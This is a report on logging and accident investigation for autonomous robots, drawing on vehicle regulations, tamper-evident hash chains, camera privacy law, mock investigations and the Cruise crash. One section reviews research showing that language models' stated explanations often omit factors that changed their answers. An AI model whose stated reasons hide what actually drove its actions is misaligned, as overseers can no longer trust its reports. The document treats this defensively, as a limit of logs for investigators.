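Road vehicles have more precise rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically while the driver does something else. The car must record when the system is switched on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the date, the time and, where relevant, the reason for the event. The software version installed at that moment must also be identifiable. UN Regulation No. 160 separately requires an event data recorder, which stores values such as speed and braking for about five seconds before a crash.

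| Rule | Required content | Retention | Does it cover the hospital robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, tracing log | Interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | Five years after upload | Yes, if it goes on the market from 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Only if its behaviour counts as self-evolving |
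| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | Only through future delegated acts |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions | Until newer entries replace the oldest | No |
| UN Regulation No. 160 | Speed, braking and similar values around a crash | Until a later event replaces them, unless the crash locks the memory | No |

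The lane-keeping rule makes it fairly easy to find out whether the driver or the car was in control. The log of a remotely supervised robot should likewise show whether the supervisor or the robot was in control. But the lane-keeping rule doesn't require a record of camera images or how the system interpreted them, so an investigator could learn that a car was driving itself but not why it failed to brake for a pedestrian.

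German law comes closer to what the hospital needs. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data when the technical supervisor intervenes, after accidents and near-accidents, after unplanned swerves, and during disruptions to operation. The data include the software version, the commands sent from outside, and the radio link's delay and available bandwidth. An investigator could use these data to check whether a supervisor had given a bad command or had received the images too late. A similar rule for hospital robots would cost manufacturers little, because a robot that accepts remote commands already handles most of this information.

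### How much data a full record produces

Suppose a robot has 30 joints, as a humanoid might, and four cameras that each produce compressed video at 5 megabits per second. The robot records each joint's commanded and measured positions 500 times a second, using 4 bytes per value.

Cameras: 4 × 5 Mbit/s = 20 Mbit/s = 2.5 MB/s, or 9.0 GB an hour

Joints: 30 × 500 × 2 × 4 bytes = 0.12 MB/s, or 0.43 GB an hour

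The total is about 9.4 GB an hour, or 151 GB in a 16-hour day. A one-terabyte drive would fill in less than a week, and a year's record would take 55 terabytes. Video accounts for 95% of the data. The hospital robot has far fewer joints, but with four such cameras it would produce almost as much.

Records of the robot's decisions take up very little space. If the robot writes ten 200-byte entries a second, it produces 115 MB in a 16-hour day and 42 GB in a year, which fits on a memory card. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to leave out the model's proposals, the outcomes of checks or the interventions.

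Compressed video may not be enough to repeat the model's decision, because compression changes the image slightly and a learned model can respond differently as a result. Many vision-language-action models shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels, with three bytes per pixel. Storing these exact inputs from four cameras ten times a second would add about 22 GB an hour before lossless compression, so keeping them only for the moments around an accident would be reasonable. Some models also start from random numbers when they generate a movement, so the log has to include those numbers or the seed that produced them.

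### Keeping only the moments around an event

With event-triggered retention, the robot continuously overwrites a short recording in temporary memory. When an event such as a contact, a protective stop or a takeover occurs, the robot saves the recording from perhaps 30 seconds before it to 30 seconds after. One minute of the full record takes up 157 MB, so fifty events a day would produce about 8 GB, roughly a twentieth of the continuous record.

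This works only if the robot detects the event. Car recorders typically respond to a speed change of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The hospital robot drives at only 3.6 km/h, so it could hit the visitor and stop instantly without reaching that threshold. It needs more sensitive triggers, such as contact with a bumper or an unexpected rise in motor current. Even those would miss a patient who never touches the robot but falls while stepping out of its way.

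Some causes also lie outside the saved minute. If a cleaner knocked a camera out of line at 9 a.m., a recording that starts at 2:07 p.m. would show the crooked picture but not the knock. If the robot delivers the wrong medicine, nobody may notice until the next day, and by then the robot has overwritten its temporary memory. A button that lets staff save the last few minutes would help only with problems they notice quickly.

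A log that contains only the contacts also lacks a record of ordinary operation, which is a less obvious loss. Like the incident database that Perez used, it can't show how often contacts happen, and it makes comparisons difficult. An investigator who finds that the robot was driving at 1.0 m/s before every contact has learned little without knowing how fast it usually drove.

The most sensible compromise is to keep the decision entries for the whole day, but keep video only around events and for a random sample of uneventful minutes. Sampling one minute per hour would add about 2.5 GB a day. The hospital could use the sample to check whether the triggers had missed anything, though the footage would also show many people uninvolved in any accident.

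### Why a stated reason doesn't prove a cause

The log of the collision includes the model's stated reason, "corridor clear", but the robot may not have driven at full speed because the model had examined the corridor and found it empty. The text would support that conclusion if it came from a conventional program with a rule that sets the speed to 1.0 m/s whenever the scanner detects nothing. Such a program can record which rule fired, so the text identifies the actual cause, provided the programmer attached the right text to the rule.

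A learned model's explanation is another output of the model. Training may have taught it to produce a plausible sentence with each movement without making the movement depend on what the sentence describes. For example, if people drove at 1.0 m/s in almost all the training examples, the model might propose that speed in both full and empty corridors and still generate "corridor clear" each time.

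Experiments with language models provide good evidence that a model's explanation can leave out a factor that changed its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both are older models and neither controlled a robot, so these percentages don't apply to the hospital.

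An explanation that a second model generates after the accident is weaker still, because it is a guess about the first model's behaviour based only on the recorded images and movements. A log should therefore record which program generated each reason and when.

Stated reasons are still useful as clues. If the entry had been "linen cart ahead", an investigator would know to check whether the model had mistaken the visitor for a cart. To test "corridor clear", the investigator could add a person to the recorded image and run the same model version again. If it still proposed 1.0 m/s, it probably hadn't chosen that speed because the corridor was empty. This test requires the exact inputs and the model version, so they are more valuable evidence than the stated reason.

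The Machinery Regulation may lead manufacturers to produce more such sentences. Section 1.1.6 requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what they are going to do and why. A nurse who reads "turning left to avoid a bed" can step aside, and to do so she needs to know the movement more than the reason. The section sets no test of whether the reason is true, so a manufacturer could satisfy its wording with a clear sentence that had little to do with how the model chose the turn.

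## Protecting the log and the people it records

The recorded camera inputs and model version can help explain why the hospital robot kept driving at 1.0 m/s, but only if they haven't changed since the collision. A failing memory chip could corrupt them, or someone could alter them deliberately. The people with the easiest access usually work for a firm that might have to pay damages. If the hospital stores the log, it can edit the entry showing that its own rules allowed that speed.

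The log also contains video of patients, children and passers-by who gave no consent. Their privacy is a reason to delete most of it quickly, although one of them may later need it as evidence.

### Why a checksum doesn't stop a forger

The checksums in the ethical black box draft by Winfield and colleagues can detect accidental damage to a record. Anyone who reads the record later can recalculate its checksum, and if a chip has flipped a single bit, the result will almost certainly differ from the stored one. The draft asks for a 64-bit checksum but reserves only eight hexadecimal characters for it, which hold 32 bits. Even a 32-bit checksum would miss random damage only about once in four billion cases.

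The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which offers no protection against forgery. Someone who changes the permitted speed in a record from 1.00 to 0.50 m/s can recalculate the checksum and store it with the altered record. Each checksum also covers only its own record, so the remaining checksums still match if someone deletes a whole record.

### Building a hash chain

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

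h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 37, add the number in the record, and keep the last three digits. If the chain starts from a random number, 123, and the first record contains 12, the first hash is 563, because 37 × 123 + 12 = 4,563. Someone then changes the second record.

| Record | Number in the record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
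|---|---|---|---|
| 1: rule set in force | 12 | 563 | 563 |
| 2: permitted speed in cm/s | 100, changed to 50 | 931 | 881 |
| 3: distance to the object in cm | 80 | 527 | 677 |

If the forger changes only the speed, the stored hash of 931 no longer matches the record. If the forger replaces that hash with 881, the third hash is wrong. The forger can recalculate the third hash too, which makes the log consistent again, but it then ends in 677 instead of 527. Only someone who knows the original final hash from another source can detect the change.

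With the toy function, the forger could restore the original ending by changing the distance from 80 to 930 cm. Finding such a change is impossible in practice with SHA-256.

### Signing keys and outside deposits

A digital signature makes it harder to recalculate the chain. The recorder signs its hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The private key should be kept in protected hardware that can sign with the key without revealing it. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), for example, puts a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module in every robot to establish the robot's identity.

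An attacker who takes control of the recorder may still be able to make it sign false entries. Key-evolution schemes limit the damage by replacing the key after each entry and destroying the old one, so an attacker who gets in at 3 p.m. can't forge entries from 2:07 p.m. According to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), these schemes require careful key management, and entries can be checked only in order.

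Neither method is enough if the manufacturer controls the recorder's software and keys. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which deals with software agents, makes a similar point about cloud logs whose integrity depends on trusting the cloud operator. This trust fails when the operator is a party to the dispute.

The robot should therefore regularly send its latest hash to someone outside the firms involved. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a "log notary" that receives hashes from smart devices but not the log entries themselves. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so one deposit a minute would add only 46 kB a day. After a collision, the hospital could also print the latest hash on the accident report it gives the visitor. If someone later changed an entry covered by that hash, she could prove it without trusting anyone's server.

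### Keeping the clocks together

A hash chain establishes the order of entries but not when they were recorded. An ordinary quartz clock that runs 20 parts per million slow loses about 1.7 seconds a day, which is longer than the interval between the hospital collision and the supervisor's stop command.

Two computers can measure the difference between their clocks by exchanging messages. The supervisor's workstation sends a message at t₁ by its own clock. The robot receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃, both by the robot's clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ by the workstation's clock. The robot's clock is then ahead by

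θ = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

Suppose the workstation's clock is two seconds slow and each message takes 0.15 s. If t₁ is 10.00, t₂ is 12.15, t₃ is 12.16 and t₄ is 10.31, the formula gives (2.15 + 1.85) / 2 = 2.00 s. If the outward message takes 0.25 s and the reply 0.05 s, the formula gives 2.10 s, because it assumes equal delays. The error can't exceed half the total travel time, which is 0.15 s here. That is accurate enough to show that the supervisor's command came 1.3 s after the contact, but not to measure the 49 milliseconds between the runtime check and the scanner's detection, so the robot's own components need a shared clock.

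An outside party can also timestamp each hash it receives and return a signed receipt. If the robot includes the receipt in its next record, that record must have been written after the receipt and before the next hash deposit. With one deposit a minute, nobody could later change an entry's time by an hour.

### What log protection costs a robot

Secure ROS 2, a set of security features for the robot software ROS 2, authenticates programs and encrypts the messages between them, but it does not protect stored logs. *AuthROS* (2022) noted that ROS 2 had not implemented the logging part of the underlying security standard. Researchers have therefore built separate recorders, several of which store hashes of their records on a distributed ledger, a database that several parties maintain jointly so that none can rewrite it alone.

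*Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for ROS 2. The recorder runs in a protected part of the computer, and it and the robot both sign each deposit, so adding a forged entry requires both keys. In a benchmark on a laptop-class processor, it lost about as many messages as the standard recorder. For a small wheeled robot that recorded 1,000 messages a second, White and colleagues estimated that depositing every hash would take about 400 kilobits per second. Depositing one hash per second for each of 20 data streams would reduce this to about 110 kilobits per second. Every message would still be in the chain, so making fewer deposits would only make an alteration harder to locate.

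In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (2024), Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues tested another system by simulating a robot, a hospital and the Ethereum ledger. Processor load stayed around 30% and network traffic didn't exceed 0.2 MB/s, but frequent hashing caused the recorder to lose messages.

| Hashing interval | Messages in the chain | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100th message | 1% | Less than 5% |
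| Every 50th message | 2% | Less than 10% |
| Every 10th message | 10% | Over 30% in some of the fastest data streams |

The 5% loss is less impressive than it looks because the published algorithm chains only one message in every 100, so a forger could change the other 99 unnoticed. The laser scanner produced about 47 messages a second, so only one scan every 2.1 s was protected. The whole hospital collision could fall between two protected scans. White and colleagues' method is better because it hashes every message and reduces only the number of deposits.

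*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) tested a hash chain on 103 simulated recordings of Unitree's G1 humanoid. The chain detected all 412 deliberate corruptions and increased storage by 1.72%. This result mainly shows that the program calculates and compares hashes correctly. Li acknowledges that someone who replaced the whole log and every outside copy of its hashes would escape detection. The prototype rechecks the entire chain before adding each record, so writing 500 records took 52 seconds. A robot that logged ten decisions a second would produce 500 records in 50 seconds, so the log would fall behind, and the delay would grow as the chain got longer. Li suggests batching the records or keeping a verified writer running, which should solve this.

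A hospital probably doesn't need a distributed ledger if everyone involved trusts one outside notary. If it uses a ledger anyway, the ledger shouldn't be part of motor control. *Secure Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration and Docking with Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain* (2022) avoids using its ledger for low-level control because the ledger can't guarantee timing.

### What a forger can still do

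The easiest way to avoid unfavourable evidence is never to record it. If a manufacturer leaves the model's proposals out of the log from the start, nobody can detect the omission by checking the hash chain. Regular entries at least make it possible to detect that someone has switched the recorder off.

The robot can also record something false. If dirt covers the scanner or a faulty program reports an occupied corridor as empty, the chain preserves the wrong reading. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that Secure ROS 2 has the same limit, because its guarantees cover data only after they enter the protected communication system. Investigators need an independent source to compare with the log, such as the hospital's fixed cameras or the motor current at the moment of contact.

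Deleting the end of the chain is harder to detect than changing its middle. Suppose the robot deposits a hash at 14:07:00 and hits the visitor 32 seconds later. If someone deletes every entry made after 14:07:00 before the next deposit, the remaining log still matches the last deposited hash. The missing deposit at 14:08:00 is suspicious, but a lost radio link could also explain it. The robot should therefore make an extra deposit as soon as it triggers a protective stop or detects contact. A forger would then have only a fraction of a second to act, unless the link was down.

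### Evidence of software changes

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of interventions in their software, whether legitimate or not, and of changes to the installed software or its configuration. They must also do so for interventions in hardware, such as a service port, that gives access to software critical for compliance.

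This wording is broader than the Regulation's five-year log of safety software versions and should cover a new vision-language-action model even if the model performs no safety function. The hospital's speed rules probably count as configuration, so the robot would also have to collect evidence of changes to them. A simple method is to hash all installed software and settings whenever the robot starts or receives an update, then add the result to the chain with the name of whoever authorised the change.

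The section says that software and data critical for compliance must be protected against accidental and intentional corruption. It is unclear whether these include the evidence the machine must keep, although evidence that anyone can edit would be of little use. The section doesn't say how long the machine must keep the evidence or require anyone outside the manufacturer to hold a copy.

If an authorised update replaces the model after an accident, the hash shows that the earlier version was different, but it can't be used to recreate that version. The manufacturer therefore also needs to archive every version it has installed.

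### Data-protection rules for a robot's cameras

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to video in which someone is identifiable, even if the hospital doesn't know the person's name.

| Principle | What it requires | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collect data for stated purposes and don't reuse them for incompatible ones | Accident video doesn't automatically become training data for the next model |
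| Minimisation | Collect only what those purposes need | Record no sound if other data are enough to explain accidents |
| Retention | Keep identifiable data only as long as necessary | Delete uneventful video automatically |
| Access | Normally give people a copy of their data within a month of a request | Give the visitor the video of her collision, with other people blurred if necessary |

The hospital can't realistically ask every passer-by for consent, so it would normally rely on a legitimate interest in safety or, if it is a public body, on a public task defined by law. Video from a ward can also reveal someone's illness, so stricter conditions apply.

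People still have a right to know about the recording. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, found that they need to know which sensors a robot has, the sensors' range and why the robot collects data. A camera symbol on the robot's side doesn't help someone who can't see it, so a spoken notice or information at the hospital entrance is also necessary.

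The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, issued guidelines on video devices in 2020. They recommend deleting footage after a few days in most cases and require stronger justification for keeping it beyond 72 hours. The Board's later guidelines on connected vehicles recommend processing data inside the vehicle where possible. The same principles apply to hospital robots, although neither document deals with them specifically.

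Decisions on camera-equipped cars are the closest precedents. In 2022, the data-protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car that filmed surrounding traffic, partly to analyse errors. The car had no signs telling other road users about the filming, and Volkswagen had neither assessed the privacy risks nor signed the required contract with the company that drove it. The authority did not object to the research drives themselves. A hospital that sends video to an outside supervision firm needs a similar contract with that firm.

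Tesla's Sentry Mode films people near parked cars. The Dutch authority investigated it and closed the case without a fine in 2023, after Tesla had made the feature less intrusive. The authority held the car's owner, not Tesla, responsible for the footage. By analogy, the hospital would be responsible for video from its robot, although a manufacturer that collected the video for training would have duties of its own.

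### Blurring, local storage and sealed logs

Blurring faces protects people if someone leaks the video, but it can remove evidence of where a visitor was looking or whether the robot's arm struck her head. Like compression, blurring can also prevent investigators from reproducing the model's decision exactly. The blurring software may also miss someone, possibly the same person the robot failed to detect. It is therefore better to blur the copies that staff view routinely and keep the original encrypted for a short time.

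Storing video on the robot limits how many people can see it. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that intimate pictures from development versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaners had reached social media after contractors received them for labelling. But local storage can still hold a lot of private information. The robot mower in *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) held more than 8.4 GB of data, including camera images and maps of the owner's property, and sent its location unencrypted. Local storage also leaves the evidence with whoever has the robot, so it works best when the robot sends only a hash of the video to an outside notary.

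If a log entry contains the hash of a video file instead of the video itself, the hospital can delete the file later without breaking the chain. Anyone can still verify the other entries, and if the hospital keeps the file, its hash shows whether the video has changed.

A sealed log goes further by encrypting the video so that no single organisation can open it. Secret sharing does this by dividing the key. For example, if the key is the number 5, it can be hidden in a straight line that has height 5 at x = 0, such as y = 5 + 3x. The hospital gets the point (1, 8), the manufacturer gets (2, 11), and an independent patients' representative gets (3, 14). Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but one point reveals nothing about it, because lines through that point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

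Under this arrangement, the hospital can't browse the video out of curiosity, and the visitor's representative needs only one firm's help to open it after an accident. If both firms refuse, she will probably need a court order. If there is no accident, the holders destroy their parts of the key after a few days, which makes even forgotten backup copies unreadable.

### When deletion destroys the visitor's evidence

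*RoboTed* (2020), a risk assessment of an imaginary robot toy, shows how the two aims conflict. It recommends deleting personal data in the cloud immediately after use, but also keeping a secure log inside the toy so that investigators can find out how a child was harmed. The log would hold only the last few hours. That is enough if a parent sees the accident, but a parent might not notice a child's fear or bruise until the next day.

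The length of an event recording involves a similar trade-off. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says continuous video recording appears to conflict with privacy rules and cites a recommendation to save the period from 30 seconds before a collision to 10 seconds after it. If the hospital robot pins the visitor against a wall, ten seconds may not show how long she was trapped or how staff freed her. Recording should therefore continue until someone confirms she is safe, even though this will also capture the people treating her.

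In a 2018 case under pre-GDPR law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice weighed privacy against the need for evidence. It allowed a driver to use dashcam video in his damages claim, even though he had broken data-protection law by filming his whole journey. The court pointed out that a dashcam can instead keep only the moments around a collision or hard braking.

The GDPR doesn't require the hospital to delete video that someone needs for a legal claim, and a person with such a claim can require the hospital to keep data it would otherwise delete. But these rules only help while the video still exists. If the robot brushes against the visitor without registering contact, and a doctor diagnoses concussion five days later, a hospital that deletes video after 72 hours will no longer have the recording.

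Keeping everyone's records longer would protect her claim but reduce the privacy of thousands of people the robot never touched. A better compromise is to keep the scanner, motor and decision entries for months, since they reveal much less about passers-by, and delete uneventful video after a few days. Staff and visitors should also have an easy way to report a suspected contact. Any report should stop video from that time and place from being deleted, even before anyone has decided whether the report is true.

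## Reconstructing an accident from the record

The hospital keeps the video because the visitor reported a suspected contact, but investigators still have to work out what happened. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, found no established way to investigate accidents with robots that work among people, so they adapted the process used in aviation, railways and healthcare. Investigators gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and recommend remedies. They ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, but not who should pay.

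### Securing the robot and its log

Once nurses have freed and treated the visitor, someone should photograph the robot before anybody moves or cleans it. A hospital would normally disinfect a robot after an injury, which could wipe away the dirt that had covered its scanner. Staff should also note whether the emergency stop button is latched, and block software updates and remote commands.

Switching the robot off can erase its temporary memory, but if it stays on, new records may overwrite old ones. A technician should therefore lock the log, copy it and calculate a hash of the copy before cutting the power. The supervision firm's workstation, the hospital's fixed cameras and the manufacturer's servers may hold evidence too. Since all these organisations might be liable, an independent person should watch the copying.

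### Aligning clocks and interviewing witnesses

After an accident, investigators can align the clocks of two devices that recorded the same event. Suppose a corridor camera that stores ten frames a second shows the contact at 14:07:41.4, while the robot's log puts it at 14:07:32.4. The camera's clock was then 9.0 s ahead of the robot's, give or take a tenth of a second. Investigators can check whether one clock runs faster than the other by comparing a second shared event, such as the robot leaving the ward desk. Once the clocks are aligned, they can use the footage to add to the timeline people the robot never detected, such as a nurse who shouted a warning.

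The timeline should give the source of each entry and include what Winfield and colleagues call "unevents", things that should have happened but didn't. In the hospital, one unevent is that the camera software never detected a person.

Witness accounts can conflict with the log without being false. The visitor might say the robot sped up before it hit her, although its wheel speed never exceeded 1.0 m/s. She was walking towards it, so the gap closed at 2.6 m/s, and she may have attributed all of that speed to the robot.

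Investigators should also interview people who were not present at the collision. A Finnish study that Winfield and colleagues cite found that only about 20% of severe accidents with industrial robots happened during undisturbed automatic operation. Many of the others involved someone dealing with a fault, so a technician who worked on the robot that morning may know more about the cause than a nurse who heard the crash.

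### Replaying the model

To find out why the model proposed continuing at 1.0 m/s, investigators can run it again on the recorded inputs. They need the exact images and the random seed from the log, as well as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the code that prepared the images, the instruction, the robot's joint positions, and any earlier images or actions the model kept in memory.

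The result may still differ because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right. Each 4 disappears in rounding, and the answer is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The chips that run large models keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts. The order of addition can change with the chip, the software library or the number of requests the chip handles together.

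In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. Answers from a robot's onboard computer should vary less if it handles one request at a time. Rounding differences might change a proposed speed from 1.0000 to 1.0001 m/s, which hardly matters, but they could also change which of two almost equally likely actions the model selects.

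Investigators should first check that the replay reproduces the proposals the model logged in the minute before the accident. If it doesn't, they may have the wrong version of the model or be missing an input. If the random seed is missing, they can run the model many times and count how often the logged proposal appears. If it appears in 940 of 1,000 runs, it was typical of the model, but if it appears in only three, it was either a rare draw or a sign that the reconstruction is wrong.

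A replay that uses recorded images also works only as long as the model repeats the robot's original actions. If the model turns left where the robot drove straight on, the next recorded image shows the corridor from the wrong position. From then on, investigators need a simulator, and their result depends on how accurately it reproduces the corridor.

### Testing alternative explanations

In a counterfactual run, investigators change one condition and calculate or simulate what would have happened. For the hospital collision, they need only the braking figures. The scanner detected the visitor 0.8 m away, and the robot hit her a third of a second later. The runs below assume that she would have kept walking at the same speed.

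| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The robot hits her at 0.41 m/s |
| Scanner detects her 0.12 s earlier | The robot stops just before contact |
| Scanner detects her 0.5 s earlier | The robot stops 1.0 m away from her |
| Robot is driving at 0.5 m/s when it detects her | The robot stops 0.22 m away from her |
| Supervisor presses stop 0.5 s after she appears on the screen | The robot hits her as before; the command arrives about 0.5 s too late |

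If the assumptions hold, the third run proves that the robot would have stopped before hitting the visitor had it detected her earlier. It doesn't prove that the scanner was defective, because half a second earlier she was still behind the door frame, where no scanner on the robot could have detected her. The result therefore supports installing a sensor above the doorway or lowering the robot's speed near doors. The last run shows that even a very attentive supervisor couldn't have prevented the contact, which matters for blame.

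The result depends heavily on what investigators hold fixed. The run at 0.5 m/s puts the robot and the visitor where they actually were at the moment of detection. If the robot had driven that slowly all the way from the ward, it would have reached the door later and might never have met her, but that would not be evidence that 0.5 m/s is safe.

Counterfactual runs are less certain with a learned model. If investigators add a person to the recorded images, the model may react to a missing shadow or a sharp edge rather than to the person. Investigators should therefore test many versions and report how often the model slowed the robot. After the Tempe crash, for example, Volvo tested 20 possible paths for the pedestrian.

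Winfield and colleagues draw a "why-because graph", which links each event to the factors without which it would not have happened. In their invented example, an elderly woman named Rose falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. It had lost its connection to the home's communication hub, disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its sensors, and it was probably too far away to hear her. Rose had also forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped because its signal went through the same hub.

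The test can miss causes when several faults occur together. If either of two faults alone would have silenced the alarm, repairing only one changes nothing, so the test identifies neither as a cause, although both need repair. Investigators should therefore also try removing faults in combination.

The first recommendations in Rose's case are to give the robot a backup connection and to send connection faults to a maintenance engineer. The robot had been announcing the faults aloud to Rose, who probably didn't understand them. The last of the six recommendations is to tell the cleaner not to use disinfectant. This order is sensible, because a backup connection still works when people forget instructions. In a hospital, where staff have to disinfect equipment, the manufacturer would need sensors that can withstand disinfectant.

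### The RoboTIPS mock investigations

RoboTIPS, a British research project, tried out this kind of investigation on three invented accidents between 2022 and 2024.

| Case | Scenario | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot, 2022 | A resident lies injured while a Pepper robot wanders about without having called for help | Five volunteers as the resident and witnesses; two investigators | Investigators correctly deduced the robot's role |
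| Toy robot dog, 2023 | A girl becomes too attached to her robot dog, and a software virus changes its behaviour | Volunteers as witnesses and investigators; nobody acted out the harm to the girl | Investigators found the cause of the dog's misbehaviour |
| Exoskeleton, 2024 | A warehouse worker wearing powered arm supports has a scuffle, then a box falls on him | Five student volunteers and a manufacturer's representative; two investigators | Investigators established a power failure, but not whether the worker had pushed his colleague |

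The care robot case followed Rose's story. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot in which only the man playing the resident knew the whole scenario. The investigators examined the scene and the log, and questioned witnesses who were not always reliable. Winfield withheld the detailed findings because the team planned to stage the accident again. RoboTIPS reports that Pepper, the robot, followed preset behaviour in the full version that July. The investigators' success is encouraging, but they didn't have to explain a decision by a learned model, which would have been much harder.

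The fullest account is of the exoskeleton accident, in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). A worker, Paul, argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls, hurts his back and says Paul pushed him. Paul carries on lifting boxes alone, against his manager's advice, until a box hits him in the face. He says the exoskeleton kept him from raising his hands to protect himself, but the manager suspects that Paul was too upset to control it properly.

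The recorder was designed to store 12 readings every second. All 12 went to zero when Paul fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right; the organisers had disconnected it. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence, but they also recommend logging a regular "heartbeat" entry because a faulty recorder could produce zeros too. The log alone therefore didn't prove that the power had failed, although Paul's account supported that conclusion.

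The log was less useful for the scuffle. It showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike, but an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from storing the muscle-sensor data. Even a complete log might not have shown whether he did. The position readings covered only Paul's elbows, so a push with straight arms might not have shown up, and readings taken once a second could easily miss a quick shove.

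The investigators interviewed the witnesses before reading the log. They later wished they had read the log first so that they could have asked more specific questions, but they also warned that a log is persuasive and incomplete. A good compromise would be to let each witness give a free account first, then read the log and interview them again. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert on the team.

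### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and she fell underneath it. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. If the taxi sped up and slowed down evenly, the dragging lasted about 3.5 seconds, too short for a remote agent to understand the scene and intervene.

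The car's software hadn't detected that the pedestrian was underneath. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that engineers from Exponent, a consultancy hired by Cruise, found that the car had also misjudged its own location and which part of it had hit her. It therefore pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

Cruise had video of the whole sequence, including the dragging. The company's account to the authorities appears in *Consent Order*, its 2024 settlement with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, and in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The entry for 24 October comes from a statement by Cruise.

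| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | In a video call with NHTSA, Cruise staff summarise the crash without mentioning the dragging. They try to show the video, but that part doesn't play |
| 3 October, later | Cruise gives NHTSA the full video, then files a written report that leaves out the dragging |
| 11 October | Cruise's ten-day report leaves it out again |
| 24 October | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise didn't disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash |
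| 3 November | Cruise describes the dragging in a written report to NHTSA for the first time |

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024). Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

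In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and to report regularly on its operations for two years. Cruise had found four earlier crash reports that lacked necessary details. In November, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors take the case to court if the company breaks its terms. California's utilities commission had pursued a separate case, in which Cruise first offered $75,000 (Fortune, 2024) and eventually paid $112,500.

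ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Later that year, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two are hard to reconcile, which is a good reason not to treat a review that a company commissions about itself as conclusive.

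NHTSA had the full video before it received the first written report, so hidden evidence alone doesn't explain the case. According to SFist (2024), the agency said it discovered the omissions after viewing video it had requested. Even a complete record therefore gives little protection if the company that holds it also controls the official description, at least until someone compares the two.

Outsiders had less evidence. Koopman (2024) based his analysis of the crash on the Quinn Emanuel review and Exponent's technical report, which Cruise had commissioned and released with redactions. Companies may also fail to produce data, as in the Benavides trial, where the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find.

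Perez proposes giving authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to stop an AI system. A similar right would help after accidents, and investigators should get the raw log as well as the company's summary.

### Who may investigate a robot accident

| Place | Who may investigate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public road in the US | The NTSB, which looks for causes; NHTSA, which looks for defects and breaches of reporting duties | Neither covers robots in buildings |
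| Workplace | An inspectorate, such as OSHA in the US or the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in Britain | OSHA protects employees, not customers or visitors |
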